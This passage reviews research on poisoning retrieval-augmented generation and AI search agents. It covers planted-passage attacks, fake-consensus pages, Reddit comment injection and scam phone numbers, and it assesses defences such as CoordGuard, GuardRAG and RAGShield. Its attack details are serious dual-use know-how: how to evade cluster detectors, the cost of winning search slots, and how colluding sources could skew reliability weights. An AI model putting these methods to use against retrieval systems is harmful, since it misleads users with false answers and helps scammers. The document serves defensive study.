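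An attacker can also write one document that claims support from many sources, instead of writing several varied documents. The attack in *ToxicRAG*, published in September 2026, plants one passage of up to 220 words per question. The passage states the accepted answer, reports invented events that overturned it, and lists authorities (15 by default) that supposedly endorse the new answer. If a stand-in model does not give the false answer after reading the passage, the model that wrote the passage revises it, at most twice.

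With four reader models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, ToxicRAG succeeded on 86% to 91% of targets from Natural Questions, 74% to 80% from HotpotQA and 61% to 63% from MS MARCO. It matched or beat the best rival single-document attack in all twelve combinations of reader and dataset, by up to 11 percentage points.

Counting documents, publishers or domains would turn up only one source here, even though the reader sees a long list of institutions in agreement. Giving each passage one vote would at least stop the invented institutions from counting separately, but the study tested no defences.

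It is unclear how much the imaginary consensus contributes. Changing the number of authorities from 5 to 25 made little difference, and the study did not include a test with one authority or none. Most of the attack's effect may come from the story of an overturned answer, as it does in CorruptRAG and MONOLOGUE.

The test collections were also tiny. For Natural Questions, the index held between 115 and 127 clean passages alongside 100 planted ones, so each question had little more than one clean passage of its own, and clean passages could hardly outnumber planted ones. Attack success rates were lowest on MS MARCO, whose index held 9,139 clean passages.

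In *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning*, Bi, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested ten search agents on planted pages promoting an invented brand. They kept the number of planted pages fixed and changed only how the pages promoted the brand. Some pages merely made a claim about it, others worked the claim into an ordinary guide or review, and others backed it with ratings, certificates and user feedback. The agents became worse at recognising planted evidence as the apparent corroboration grew.

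Something similar has already happened on the live web. Bi and colleagues describe a televised consumer investigation in March 2026 in which investigators invented a fitness tracker called Apollo-9 and spread fake expert reviews, rankings and testimonials for it online. Several chatbots then listed it among their top recommendations. Because the product was invented, it had no established reputation for the fake pages to contradict.

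### Sites that only look separate

In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) came closest to testing separate publishers, though they simulated the sites. They gave 13 models 44 questions asking for a product or service recommendation, and replaced some of the ten search results with invented pages. In one attack, the top three results appeared to come from different kinds of source, such as an institution, a news outlet and a forum. Each recommended the attacker's product without mentioning the other two. The attack succeeded 25% of the time on average, ranging from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 73% for Gemini 3 Flash.

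The researchers then varied the number of invented pages shown to Gemini 3 Flash. The attack succeeded on 39% of questions with one page, 55% with two and 77% with three. Repeating a single institutional page had almost no effect. The repeated page came from a different attack, based on forged credentials, so the comparison is imperfect. Still, it suggests that the number of distinct-looking sources affects this model more than the number of results.

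When the invented pages cited one another, average success rose to 37%. The citations revealed that the pages were not independent, but they also pointed to an impressive-looking authority, which seems to have had more influence on most models.

A model that resists ordinary product claims may still accept a false consensus on an unfamiliar subject. When three pages agreed, GPT-5.4 mini endorsed the attacker's product in only 2% of cases, yet it accepted 17 of 18 invented add-ons for AI agents. The larger GPT-5.5 accepted 16. Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted none, but it wrongly rejected a real add-on platform in eight of ten cases when the results were unpoisoned.

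*Networked Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web* (Boots, 2026) found no clear effect from the number of publishers alone. The study gave Qwen3 4B, a small model, three reports that all relied on one unsupported claim. The model treated the claim as verified in 75.0% of cases when the reports came from one publisher and in 78.3% when they came from several. Error rates were so high in both conditions that the test could easily have missed a real effect. The invented pages in the search experiment differed in content and style as well as publisher, so the site names may have contributed little there too.

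### What the attackers did not have to control

Each attack supplies a kind of variety that some defence uses as a sign of trustworthiness, but the attackers in these tests did not have to work to get their documents into the collection or the search results.

| Attack | Planted passages per question | What varies | Where the passages appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polymorphic Sybils | 6 | Wording | Among Wikipedia passages |
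| CPA-RAG | 5 | Wording, through several writing models | In test collections and private workspaces |
| Divide and Doubt | 5 | Wording, style and line of argument | Among Wikipedia passages |
| ToxicRAG | 1 | Authorities named in the text | In small test collections |
| Simulated consensus | 3 | Apparent site and type of page | In simulated search results |

None of these attackers had to publish through several real publishers. Li, Zhang and colleagues came closest to a commercial setting. Their attacks had success rates of 91% to 97% on three platforms for building RAG applications, but they uploaded the documents themselves and did not test crawling, provenance records or checks on trusted sources.

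A limit of one passage per publisher would hinder some attacks more than others. An attacker with one site could use only the single-passage version of Divide and Doubt, which omits the doubt passage. ToxicRAG would be unaffected. The six varied passages in Lee and Kim's benchmark would need six sites, which cost far more than rewording. CPA-RAG produced each passage in about 20 seconds with eight calls to language models. *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (2026) notes that older, established domains are scarcer and more expensive than obscure ones. An attacker can avoid that expense if the system counts new domains, or separate accounts on open platforms, as separate publishers.

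## Detecting coordinated groups of passages

Even when coordinated passages are worded differently, they all have to match the question and support the same claim, so their embeddings tend to be close together. Clean passages on the topic usually cover different facts, so their embeddings are further apart. For PoisonedRAG's passages on HotpotQA, *GuardRAG* reports an average distance of 0.35 between two planted passages, 0.65 between two clean ones and 0.74 between a planted and a clean one.

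Several defences look for such a tight group and delete all of it, instead of keeping one passage as deduplication does.

### Clustering, then consulting the model's memory

*TrustRAG* (Zhou, Lee and colleagues, 2025) splits the retrieved passages into two clusters with K-means, which assigns each passage to the nearer of two centres, moves each centre to the middle of its cluster, and repeats until nothing changes. It then discards a cluster if its members are suspiciously alike. A single planted passage may share a cluster with clean ones, so TrustRAG also checks word overlap within the cluster and keeps the passages if the overlap is low.

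In a second stage, the reader model generates text about the question from what it learned in training. It compares this text with the remaining passages, drops those that conflict or are irrelevant, and selects which source to answer from.

The second stage matters most when only one passage is planted, because clustering then has no group to find. In that setting, with Llama 3.1 8B on Natural Questions, the PoisonedRAG attack succeeded on 73% of questions without a defence, 50% with clustering alone and 9% with both stages. At higher poisoning rates, clustering alone cut the success rate to between 2% and 19%.

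Si, Zhu and colleagues (2025) object in *SeCon-RAG* that clustering also throws away useful passages on the same topic. Their system removes a document only if a second test also flags it. In this test, a language model lists the people and things in the document and the relations between them, then compares this structure with those of ten documents the researchers had verified by hand. Later, the model judges whether each retrieved passage fits the question, the other passages and its own knowledge. This judgement contributed most. With a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model on heavily poisoned HotpotQA questions, removing the two-test filter raised attack success from 8% to 25%, while removing the model's judgement raised it to 56%.

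Both systems therefore work best on questions the model could have answered without retrieval. Llama 3.1 8B could answer 70% of Zhou and colleagues' Natural Questions without retrieval. In the test by Li and colleagues, the reader model could answer only 15.5% of the questions this way, and TrustRAG's second stage lowered attack success from 31.3% to 27.0% but cut clean accuracy from 29.9% to 21.7%. People use retrieval for questions about a company's internal files or this week's news because the model can't answer them alone, so these uses are closer to Li and colleagues' test.

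### Similarity as a good sign and as a bad one

GRADA, a reranking method from Zheng, Gema and colleagues (2025), in *GRADA*, rests on the opposite assumption about similarity. It treats the planted passage as an outsider that resembles the question but not the other passages. The system retrieves ten passages and links each pair with a weight:

w(i, j) = max{ sim(i, j) − α[sim(i, q) + sim(j, q)], 0 }

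The subtraction weakens the links of passages that closely match the question q, including any into which an attacker has copied the question. A version of PageRank, which Google developed to rank web pages, then gives high scores to passages with strong links to other high-scoring passages. The reader receives the five highest-scoring passages.

Zheng and colleagues planted only one passage per question, partly because a clustering step could merge repetitive ones. With GPT-3.5 on Natural Questions, GRADA's ranking cut PoisonedRAG's success rate from 55.7% to about 3%. However, several planted passages can link strongly to one another, and the ranking may then promote them. When Li and colleagues tested GRADA against three coordinated passages, the attack succeeded on 24.5% of exposed questions when the ranking ignored relevance to the question, and on 35.2% at the highest weight on relevance.

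They found a similar problem with a simplified version of SeCon-RAG that splits the context into two clusters and keeps the more consistent one. The attack succeeded on 40.7% of questions because the more consistent cluster was often the one with the planted passages. This result shows the risk of rewarding consistency, but it is not a fair test of SeCon-RAG because Si and colleagues' full system does not use this rule.

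*Rescuing the Unpoisoned* (Kim, Lee and Koo, 2025) introduces RAGDefender, which first estimates how many passages are planted. For questions that one passage can answer, it groups the passages into two clusters and checks whether most passages share the same prominent words. If they do, it uses the size of the larger cluster as its estimate. Otherwise, it uses the size of the smaller one. It then removes that many passages, choosing those that appear most often among the most similar pairs. When Gemini answered the questions and there were four planted passages for every clean one, RAGDefender reduced attack success from 89% to 2%. It makes no extra calls to a language model and ran about 12 times as fast as RobustRAG.

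Since neither of RAGDefender's two clusters can be empty, it always removes at least one passage, even from a clean context, and always leaves at least one, even if all are planted. Kim and colleagues assume that at least one clean passage reaches the context. In the HotpotQA tests by Chen and colleagues, planted passages nearly filled the context, which may be why RAGDefender had almost no effect there.

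A filter can also examine passages one at a time. RAGuard, the system presented in *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (Cheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025), splits each passage in two and measures how poorly a language model predicts each half. It removes a passage if either half is unusually hard to predict, if the halves differ greatly in predictability, or if the passage matches the question too closely. This can catch a lone planted passage that is clumsily written, but a fluent one is much harder to detect.

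### How CoordGuard finds and scores a group

CoordGuard, Li and colleagues' detector, looks for a group whose members are close both to each other and to the question. Let s(i) be the similarity of passage i to the question, and S(i, j) the similarity between passages i and j. CoordGuard first weights each pair by the less relevant of its two passages:

W(i, j) = S(i, j) · min{ s(i), s(j) }

Two passages that resemble each other but have little to do with the question therefore get a low value. Typical values of W differ from one question to the next, so CoordGuard rescales them:

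Z(i, j) = [W(i, j) − median(W)] / [MAD(W) + ε]

MAD is the median absolute deviation, the typical distance of the values from their median, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. CoordGuard links two passages when Z exceeds 1. Passages connected by links, directly or through others, form a group.

Suppose the context for the question about OpenAI's CEO contains three planted passages, each with a relevance of 0.90, and two clean ones with relevances of 0.80 and 0.70.

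| Pair | Number of pairs | Similarity | Lower relevance | W | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two planted | 3 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 2.54 |
| Planted and more relevant clean | 3 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.00 |
| Planted and less relevant clean | 3 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.35 | −1.00 |
| Two clean | 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.08 |

The median of the ten values of W is 0.48 and the MAD is 0.13. Only the planted pairs exceed 1, so the three planted passages form a group and the clean ones stay separate. If there are several groups, CoordGuard picks the one with the highest score:

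Φ(C) = D(C) · R(C) · log(1 + |C|)

D is the average similarity within the group C, R is its members' average relevance, and |C| is its size. Here the score is 0.90 × 0.90 × log 4, or about 1.12.

Rewording helps the attacker less here than against MMR. If the planted passages had a similarity of 0.70 to one another, Z would be 1.15 and the group would still form. In this example, the links disappear only when the similarity falls below about 0.68.

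CoordGuard has one mode that always removes the top group and a gated mode that removes it only if its score exceeds a threshold. The operator sets the threshold by running the detector on clean retrievals. If it is set at the 80th percentile of the clean scores, the system removes the top group for about a fifth of clean questions. Neither mode needs examples of poisoned passages.

### What the deletion gains and costs

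Li and colleagues compared the modes on Natural Questions, using the same set-up as in their tests of MMR and voting. CoordGuard used similarities from two encoders, E5 and Contriever.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Attack success, exposed questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.8% | 57.6% |
| TrustRAG, clustering only | 29.9% | 31.3% |
| TrustRAG, both stages | 21.7% | 27.0% |
| CoordGuard, always removing (E5) | 19.2% | 16.7% |
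| CoordGuard, always removing (Contriever) | 25.4% | 21.1% |
| CoordGuard, gated at the 80th percentile (Contriever) | 31.5% | 33.1% |

Always removing the group gives the lowest attack success, but it loses too many correct answers to suit a system that attackers seldom target. With E5, it prevents the attacker's answer on 40.9 of every 100 exposed questions and loses 13.6 correct answers per 100 clean ones. If preventing an attacker's answer and losing a correct one count equally, the gains exceed the losses only when more than about a quarter of questions are poisoned. The gated version prevents 24.5 and loses 1.3, which lowers that threshold to about 5%.

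The comparison is less favourable when only correct answers are counted. Under attack, always removing the group raised the share of correct answers only from 15.8% to 20.0%, because deleting false passages does not supply true ones. Li and colleagues therefore refilled the empty places with passages from further down the keyword ranking. On questions where the attack had originally succeeded, correct answers rose from 21.0% to 40.2%. However, the lower ranks contained no poison in this set-up. When the researchers forced the deleted passages into the refill pool, choosing by relevance brought poison back.

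The gain comes from deleting a linked group of passages, not merely from shortening the context. On questions where a group had formed, attack success was 13.8% with CoordGuard. Deleting the same number of passages at random gave 46.9%, as reported earlier, and deleting the least relevant ones gave 57.1%. The exact scoring formula matters little, since choosing the group by size alone gave 14.4% and choosing it by relevance alone gave 12.8%.

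The loss of clean accuracy varies with the dataset. On HotpotQA, always removing the group cut attack success from 73.5% to 30.9% and clean accuracy by only 1.6 points. The trade-off was worse with larger contexts. With 20 passages, CoordGuard deleted nearly 16 on average, which reduced attack success to 10.3% but also lowered clean accuracy from 20.4% to 12.1%. Only the gated mode is practical at that size.

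### A lone passage and divergent arguments

A single planted passage has no other planted passage to form a group with. In the controlled test described earlier, always removing the top group left attack success at 21.3% with one planted passage, compared with 6.7% with two and 8.1% with three. Attack success with one planted passage was 48.4% without a defense, so CoordGuard still helped, probably because it grouped the planted passage with clean passages about the same subject and deleted them together. Li and colleagues did not test attacks designed to work with one document, such as CorruptRAG and MONOLOGUE.

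They tested whether an attacker could break up the group by varying the arguments. The three planted passages gave mutually incompatible evidence for the same false answer. Without a defence, this raised the attack's success rate from 55.8% to 67.8%. With CoordGuard, the rate stayed at about 15%. A group still formed on 94.5% of questions, and its average score rose slightly.

CoordGuard is hard to evade by changing the argument in each planted passage, because each passage still has to discuss the subject of the question. Groups formed just as often when each planted passage gave a different wrong answer. CoordGuard thus detects a concentration of passages around the question, whether or not they agree, so a high score is not evidence of a coordinated claim.

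An attacker who can calculate the score succeeds more often. Choosing candidate passages with lower scores raised attack success from 18.0% to 21.9% when CoordGuard always removed the top group. The gate was more vulnerable at strict settings. With the threshold at the 95th percentile, it intervened on 13% of attacked questions, down from 33%, and the attack succeeded on 50.5%. Li and colleagues did not test an attacker who optimises passages against the whole system.

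### When true passages form the group

If we replaced "Tim Cook" with "Sam Altman" in all three planted passages of the worked example, the passages would be accurate, but their embeddings would hardly change, so CoordGuard would still delete them. Three accurate news reports on the same appointment can be as similar to each other as three planted passages, so no similarity threshold can reliably separate the two cases. CoordGuard scored a random poisoned question higher than a random clean one only 66% to 74% of the time, depending on the encoder, compared with 50% for guessing.

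When CoordGuard always removes the top group, it intervenes on 90% of clean questions and 92% of poisoned ones. Li and colleagues found that in 80% of the clean questions where this lowered accuracy, only one source supported the answer, and its passages formed the deleted group. Near-duplicates accounted for only 1% of these cases, so removing copies beforehand would not have prevented the damage.

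Supporting passages that differ more in content would be more likely to survive filtering, so varied retrieval could help a detector. Using separate publishers would not be enough, because their reports of the same fact may still have similar embeddings.

GuardRAG, a related defence, shows this drawback more directly. It retrieves ten passages instead of five, drops near-copies and merges nearby passages into clusters. To set the distance cutoff for merging, it lists each passage's distance to its closest neighbour and takes the middle of the largest gap in the list. It then scores each cluster of at least three passages by relevance, size and compactness, much as CoordGuard does, and deletes the highest-scoring cluster.

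On ordinary clean retrieval, accuracy with GuardRAG was 90%. Adding near-identical copies of the correct passages left it at 90%, because the system dropped the copies before clustering. Adding paraphrases of the correct passages reduced it to 72%, and GuardRAG deleted more than a third of the clean documents. Paraphrases are too different for the duplicate filter to catch but similar enough to form a cluster. Independent reports of the same fact are likely to be about as similar to each other as paraphrases, so GuardRAG may penalise them more than reprints.

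In one example, the question was which county contains Macungie, Pennsylvania. Of the ten passages, five planted ones gave Montgomery County, four true ones gave Lehigh County, and one was an apartment listing. GuardRAG put the planted and true passages in one cluster and deleted it, leaving only the listing. The model still answered "Lehigh County", presumably from its training data. If its training data had not covered the subject, it would have had no useful passage to answer from.

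### Tests against varied passages

GuardRAG's main results come from attacks with little variety. With five planted passages, PoisonedRAG's average success rate against GuardRAG across six readers was 4.0% on HotpotQA, 0.8% on Natural Questions and 8.0% on MS MARCO. For GPT-4o on HotpotQA, with ten passages in both cases, the rate was 30% without a defence and 8% with GuardRAG.

Two further tests on HotpotQA varied the planted passages. One split them into a group of three and a group of two with different content, and GuardRAG cut attack success from 76% to 6%. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because GuardRAG deletes only one cluster yet removed 99% of the planted passages, so the two groups must nearly always have ended up in the same cluster. In the other test, the attacker knew the defence and picked five passages from 15 candidates to spread them out. GuardRAG removed 72% of them,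 and attack success fell from 77% without a defence to 23%, but accuracy was only 64%.

*ShieldRAG* tests a mixed attack, in which each planted passage uses one of three attack methods chosen at random, so that passages with the same false answer have less in common. This weakened TrustRAG's clustering defence. With Llama 3.1 8B and five planted passages, PoisonedRAG alone succeeded against TrustRAG on 2% of Natural Questions targets and 7% of HotpotQA targets, while the mixed attack succeeded on 13% and 21%.

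ShieldRAG's own defence filters passages and runs a second search instead of looking for groups. It first drops passages that share unusually few or many words with the question. The reader then answers from each remaining passage separately and rewrites the question around each answer. The second search uses these new questions and excludes the passages that produced the answers. For the question about OpenAI, the system would search separately for evidence about Tim Cook and about Sam Altman. The reader filters the results and combines them with its own knowledge.

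| Dataset | No defence | TrustRAG | ShieldRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 88% | 21% | 14% |
| Natural Questions | 64% | 13% | 5% |
| MS MARCO | 66% | 14% | 10% |

The table gives the mixed attack's success rate with five planted passages. ShieldRAG did better than TrustRAG on all three datasets, but it took nearly five times as long as an undefended system. Removing the step that draws on the model's own knowledge raised attack success on Natural Questions from 5% to 14%. Excluding the first passages from the second search does not ensure that the new passages are independent, because the same attacker may have written both sets. In a separate HotpotQA test, rewriting the attacker's passages to pass the word filter raised attack success from 20% to 27%. The study did not test planted passages written for the second round of questions.

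None of these studies tests CoordGuard, GuardRAG or ShieldRAG against the two attacks built most deliberately around variety: Lee and Kim's sets of reworded passages, and Divide and Doubt. Li and colleagues cite Lee and Kim's benchmark but do not use it. Chen and colleagues tested Divide and Doubt against eight defences, but not against the newer detectors. It got past two of the eight, TrustRAG and SeCon-RAG, far more often than PoisonedRAG did.

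CoordGuard would probably catch many of Lee and Kim's sets, which differ in vocabulary but stay close in the embedding space. Its performance against Divide and Doubt is harder to predict. Divide and Doubt uses a different argument in each passage, which resembles the test that CoordGuard passed, but Chen and colleagues planted five passages, enough to fill all five places in the context. CoordGuard compares each pair of passages with the other pairs in the same context. If every passage is planted, it has no clean pairs for comparison, and it may find no group if the passages are all equally close to one another. When Li and colleagues planted five of their own passages instead of three, attack success with CoordGuard rose from 17.9% to 38.3%, compared with 55.7% without a defence.

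## Provenance, source reliability and the open web

A cap on passages per publisher limits an attacker only if the system can identify who controls each publisher and if gaining control of another credible one is expensive. On the web, software can usually identify a source only by its domain name, which may belong to a newspaper, a platform with millions of users, or a person who recently registered thirty sites.

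### What three places cost

With k = 5 and one passage per domain, a majority takes three retrieved domains. Names are cheap, since a new .com address costs little more than ten dollars a year. Getting a new site to rank is harder. If it costs c to register and fill a domain, and a share p of the attacker's domains reach the top five for the question, three places cost about

3c / p

At $20 per domain and one success in ten, that comes to 30 domains and $600. These inputs are illustrative, and p varies widely, perhaps from close to zero for a question that major news sites have covered to close to one for a question that nobody else has written about. The same 30 domains can also host pages on thousands of other questions, which spreads the cost.

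A system can make poisoning more expensive by favouring old, well-linked domains, which are scarce. An attacker can respond by hacking an established site or posting on one that accepts contributions. Liu and colleagues paid $14 for posts on five platforms, so an attacker could obtain a majority of the retrieved documents very cheaply if three of the posts ranked.

The price also depends on what the system counts as one source:

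| Counted as one source | What three places require | Difficulty for the system |
|---|---|---|
| An account | Three accounts, often free | One person can open many |
| A domain | Three domains that rank, or posts on three platforms | All users of a platform share one place |
| An owner | Three cooperating owners, or hacked pages at three | Ownership records are often private or missing |

Only the last row comes close to the assumption behind the cap, and it needs information that web search rarely provides.

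### User posts on pages that already rank

An attacker who adds text to a popular page doesn't have to pay for ranking. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) measured how well this works. 404 Media reported on the Cornell Tech study in June 2026, in *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search*. Deep-research agents write long reports with citations by splitting a question into many web searches, so one might expect them to draw on a wide range of sources.

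The researchers asked three open systems, all using GPT-4o mini to write the answers, 176 questions on 11 topics. The systems' searches often returned the same few pages. One system, OmniThink, retrieved the same YouTube video for 11 questions comparing products. Pages from platforms such as Reddit, YouTube and Facebook made up 17% to 23% of the URLs retrieved.

For each topic and system, the researchers chose the user-editable page that came up most often. To simulate a comment on that page, software intercepted the search results and added about 13 words promoting an invented product or business to the page's snippet. If a search did not return the page, the attack had no effect.

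| Share of reports | Co-STORM | STORM | OmniThink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search returned the planted text | 60.6% | 76.2% | 57.4% |
| Report named the invented product, when the text was returned | 50.6% | 48.6% | 37.8% |
| Report named the invented product, all questions | 30.7% | 37.1% | 21.7% |

Planting the text on three pages raised the figures in the bottom row to between 33% and 46%. In another test, the systems received whole Reddit threads with about 130 planted words at the end. The planted text was typically at most 4% of what the system retrieved, yet 18% to 31% of all reports named the product.

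Getting a model to name a product is a weaker result than getting it to replace a correct answer. In one report on Mexican restaurants near Austin, Texas, an invented restaurant called Sol Azteca appeared below a well-known real one. That is enough for a seller, but it would not count as a success in many of the poisoning studies described earlier.

A domain cap does not stop this attack, which needs only one passage from reddit.com. Treating every Reddit account as a separate publisher would be worse, since the attacker could then fill several retrieval slots. An attacker could build a majority from posts on three platforms, but this should be uncommon on most topics because user posts filled only about a fifth of the slots.

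Blocking these platforms stops it. When Zhang and colleagues removed eight of them from Co-STORM's searches, an automatic rating of its reports fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. They still consider blocking harmful because such ratings may not reflect the loss of first-hand advice, which may be the most useful material for questions about cancelling a contract or choosing a dating app.

Commercial products differ widely in their exposure to user posts, which accounted for 12.1% of the citations from Gemini Deep Research but only three of 748 from OpenAI's. The researchers did not attack either product because that would have meant putting false text on the live web. After an early version of the paper attracted publicity, moderators of a Reddit forum on medical supplements reported that others were already carrying out attacks of this kind, and changed their rules. The researchers then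 simulated the attack on 460 supplement questions, and Co-STORM named a non-existent compound in 10% of its reports.

### Learning which sources to trust

If a system cannot establish who controls a source, it can try to learn how often the source is right. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, do this by comparing sources with one another across many questions. Their system, RA-RAG, searches each source separately, and the reader gives one answer per source. The final answer is the one with the largest total weight:

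ŷ = argmax over u of Σ vᵢ · 1(ŷᵢ = u)

Here ŷᵢ is the answer from source i, vᵢ is that source's weight, and the last factor is 1 if the source gave answer u and 0 otherwise.

The weights come from a set of test questions whose correct answers the system does not know. At first, every source has a weight of 1. The system takes a weighted vote on each test question, then calculates wᵢ, the share of source i's answers that agree with the winners, leaving out replies of "I don't know". With N sources, the new weight is

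vᵢ = N · wᵢ − 1

The system repeats both steps until the weights settle. With nine sources, one that agrees with the vote 90% of the time gets a weight of 7.1, and one that agrees 10% of the time gets −0.1.

To save computation on live questions, RA-RAG checks sources from most to least reliable, skips any without an answer, and stops once it has answers from four sources. With 1,000 sources, this cut the text processed per question by 99% and lowered accuracy only from 78.0% to 76.8%.

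Hwang and colleagues tested the method on nine constructed sources. Each source had documents on about 60% of the questions and was right on either 90% or 10% of those. The next table gives accuracy on Natural Questions with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. RobustRAG pools the passages regardless of source.

| Unreliable sources among nine | RobustRAG | One equal vote per source | RA-RAG | Vote using the true reliabilities |
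|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.6% | 74.0% | 73.7% | 74.5% |
| 4 | 45.7% | 63.4% | 69.6% | 69.9% |
| 5 | 36.8% | 55.7% | 67.2% | 67.0% |
| 7 | 20.1% | 32.7% | 55.8% | 55.8% |

Comparing the second and third columns is also the closest thing to a test of voting by publisher instead of by passage. Giving each source one vote did much better, but the two methods also differ in how many passages they use and how they combine answers.

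RA-RAG's result looks surprisingly good for a test in which only two of the nine sources were usually right, but the way the researchers built the seven unreliable sources explains much of it. Each unreliable source picked its false answer at random from nine possibilities, so two false answers to the same question matched only one time in nine, whereas true answers matched each other.

### What collusion would do to the weights

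An attacker's sources would all give the same false answer. Hwang and colleagues did not test this, but the formulas show what could happen.

Suppose one attacker controls five of the nine sources and has them give the same false answer to every test question. If all nine sources answer, the false answer wins the first vote by at least five to four. The attacker's sources agree with every winner and each get a weight of 8, while the honest sources agree with none and get −1. The false answer then wins every later round, and the attacker's sources keep the higher weight.

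An attacker needs only three of the nine sources. These three answer every test question correctly, which gives each a weight of 8, slightly above the 7.1 of an honest source that is right 90% of the time. On the target question, all three give the same false answer. RA-RAG consults them first because they have the best records, then adds one honest source and stops to save computation. The false answer wins by 24 to 7.1. If all nine sources voted, the result would be much closer, because the six honest ones would contribute a total of about 23 for the true answer on average, given that only 60% of them would have documents on the question.

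Honest copying also distorts the weights. Sites that reprint the same agency stories agree with one another, which can raise all their scores even if none of them has checked the facts.

Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that a reliable source may suddenly publish falsehoods after someone hijacks its account, and that its weight would stay high until the next update. Estimating reliability also requires material to compare. In a test on real claims by two politicians and an account on X, with Google News as the collection, the estimates came within eight percentage points of the share of claims found true by fact-checking. But news is unusually well covered, and the researchers expect difficulty with specialised topics. Most sites on the open web would have no reliability record because they would answer none of the test questions.

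### What a signature proves

Provenance records establish where a document came from before anyone compares its content. *RAGShield* (Patil, 2026) proposes such a system for government agencies, based on the methods software companies use to check where their code comes from.

Each document arrives with a record of its source, the date, a trust level and a hash, a short code that changes if the text changes. The source signs the record with a private key. Anyone can check the signature, but nobody without the key can produce one. RAGShield rejects documents with missing or invalid signatures, then ranks the rest by

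score = similarity · τ^α

where τ is the trust level and α sets how much it counts. Laws and official regulations have τ = 1.0, publications from an agency such as the tax office 0.8, and comments from the public 0.3. With α = 1, a public comment with a similarity of 0.90 scores 0.27, while a tax office page with a similarity of only 0.60 scores 0.48. Copying the question into a passage no longer guarantees a high rank.

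Another layer compares each new document with those already in the collection. It flags a document if it covers the same subject as an authoritative one but is not nearly identical to it, if there are too few similar documents to corroborate it, or if it lies far from the others on its topic.

| Attack | No defence | Signatures only | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider, unsigned document | 13.0% | 0% | 0% |
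| Outsider, forged signature | 8.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Hidden text in a file | 8.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Insider with a valid key | 8.0% | 8.0% | 0% |
| Insider who also plants corroborating documents | 11.0% | 11.0% | 0% |
| Insider who edits existing documents | Not reported | Not reported | 17.5% |

As the rows for insiders show, a signature proves only that the holder of a key approved the text. The holder may be mistaken, dishonest or careless with the key. In the battery example, the company could validly sign its press release and all six news sites could validly sign their reprints, but the twenty-hour claim would still rest on the company's word alone.

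In the last row, the insider changed single numbers, such as 1788 to 1789, in documents already in the collection. RAGShield's comparisons skip established documents, and the edits barely moved the embeddings, so nothing flagged them. Storing each document's hash and requiring a new signature after any change would expose the edit, but would not reveal which number was right.

The zeros in the table are weaker evidence than they appear. The collection had only 500 passages, Patil simulated the signatures, and no deployed language model answered the questions. The rule for contradictions is also crude, since it measures similarity and cannot detect whether two texts disagree. A genuine update to a tax rule would be similar but not identical to the old rule, and so would a false one. The reported false-alarm rate of zero may be weak evidence of how the rule handles genuine updates, because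 the comparisons apply only to new documents.

Patil also argues that if a share p of the documents carry valid signatures, attack success falls to at most 1 − p times its original level. This holds when p is 1 and the system accepts nothing unsigned. For lower values of p, it doesn't follow if the system still accepts new unsigned documents, because an attacker will add them where they will affect the answer. The PoisonedRAG experiments showed that a few planted passages can be enough for an attack to succeed, even in a huge collection.

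Trust levels can also reduce source diversity. For legal and medical questions, RAGShield accepts only sources with a trust level of at least 0.8, which in its scheme means laws, regulations and agency publications. This excludes most attackers, but also any outside organisation that might have noticed a mistake in an agency's guidance.

### Closed collections and open search

A company that runs its own document collection can record who uploaded each file, when, and which earlier document it came from. It can then cap the number of passages retrieved from each author or department, or count all files derived from the same report as a single vote. To add a second source, an attacker would have to compromise a second employee.

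These records are only as reliable as the channels through which documents enter the collection. Many collections take in pages from shared wikis, as well as customer emails and support tickets, which outsiders can write. The operator can at least label such material by origin and not count it as confirmation of an internal document.

Open search has no comparable record. A secure connection to a website shows that a page came from that domain, but not who owns the domain, whether someone has hacked it, or where the page's author found the information. RAGShield treats such a connection as its lowest level of provenance and limits trust to 0.5. According to Patil, even government bodies mostly lack the infrastructure to sign documents, although the US Government Publishing Office already signs the Federal Register.

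Web systems rely on search ranking instead of provenance. ReliabilityRAG does so explicitly, on the assumption that it is hard for an attacker to get into the top results. Since 2025, fraudsters have repeatedly got their pages into the sources that AI search uses.

### False support numbers and fake shops

Frank on Fraud's *AI Search Poisoning* describes a Las Vegas property developer who asked Google's AI for his cruise's customer service number in August 2025. The man who answered at the number it gave knew the pickup location and quoted accurate prices, and the next morning there were fraudulent charges on the developer's card. An OECD incident record from the same month, *Google AI Overviews Directs Users to Scam Phone Numbers* (2025), describes several such losses.

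Investigations by security companies suggest how the numbers got there. Woodard (2025), in *Engine Fault*, describes a campaign with more than 150 fake support pages that impersonated 14 airlines, or about 11 pages per airline. If those pages were on separate domains, they could fill all five places even under a limit of one passage per domain. In December 2025, the security company Aurascape published an investigation, also reported by Gizmodo and others, that found scam numbers in answers from Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews. Frank on Fraud explains that the scammers had flooded the web with false numbers on hacked sites rather than breaking into the AI systems.

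In September 2026, NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские эксперты* (2026) reported on a campaign in which attackers got false phone numbers, email addresses and links into answers from AI systems, including ChatGPT and Gemini.

When a question has one authoritative source, as with an airline's support number, it is better to answer from the organisation's official site alone than from diverse sources. The airline decides what its number is, and other correct pages can only copy it. If a system retrieves five passages and allows one per domain, only one can come from the airline's site. If three of the others come from hacked sites that give the same false number, a vote by domain will choose that number over the airline's.

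Finding the official site can also be difficult. *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, November 2026) describes a test in which the company Podqi asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity where to buy products from about 151 brands. Perplexity showed risky sites in 15% of its answers, ChatGPT in 8% and Gemini in 4%. Some of these sites impersonated real retailers, and others had taken over the names of defunct ones. Of the answers that showed a risky site, 57% recommended it, 34% listed it without comment and 9% warned against it.

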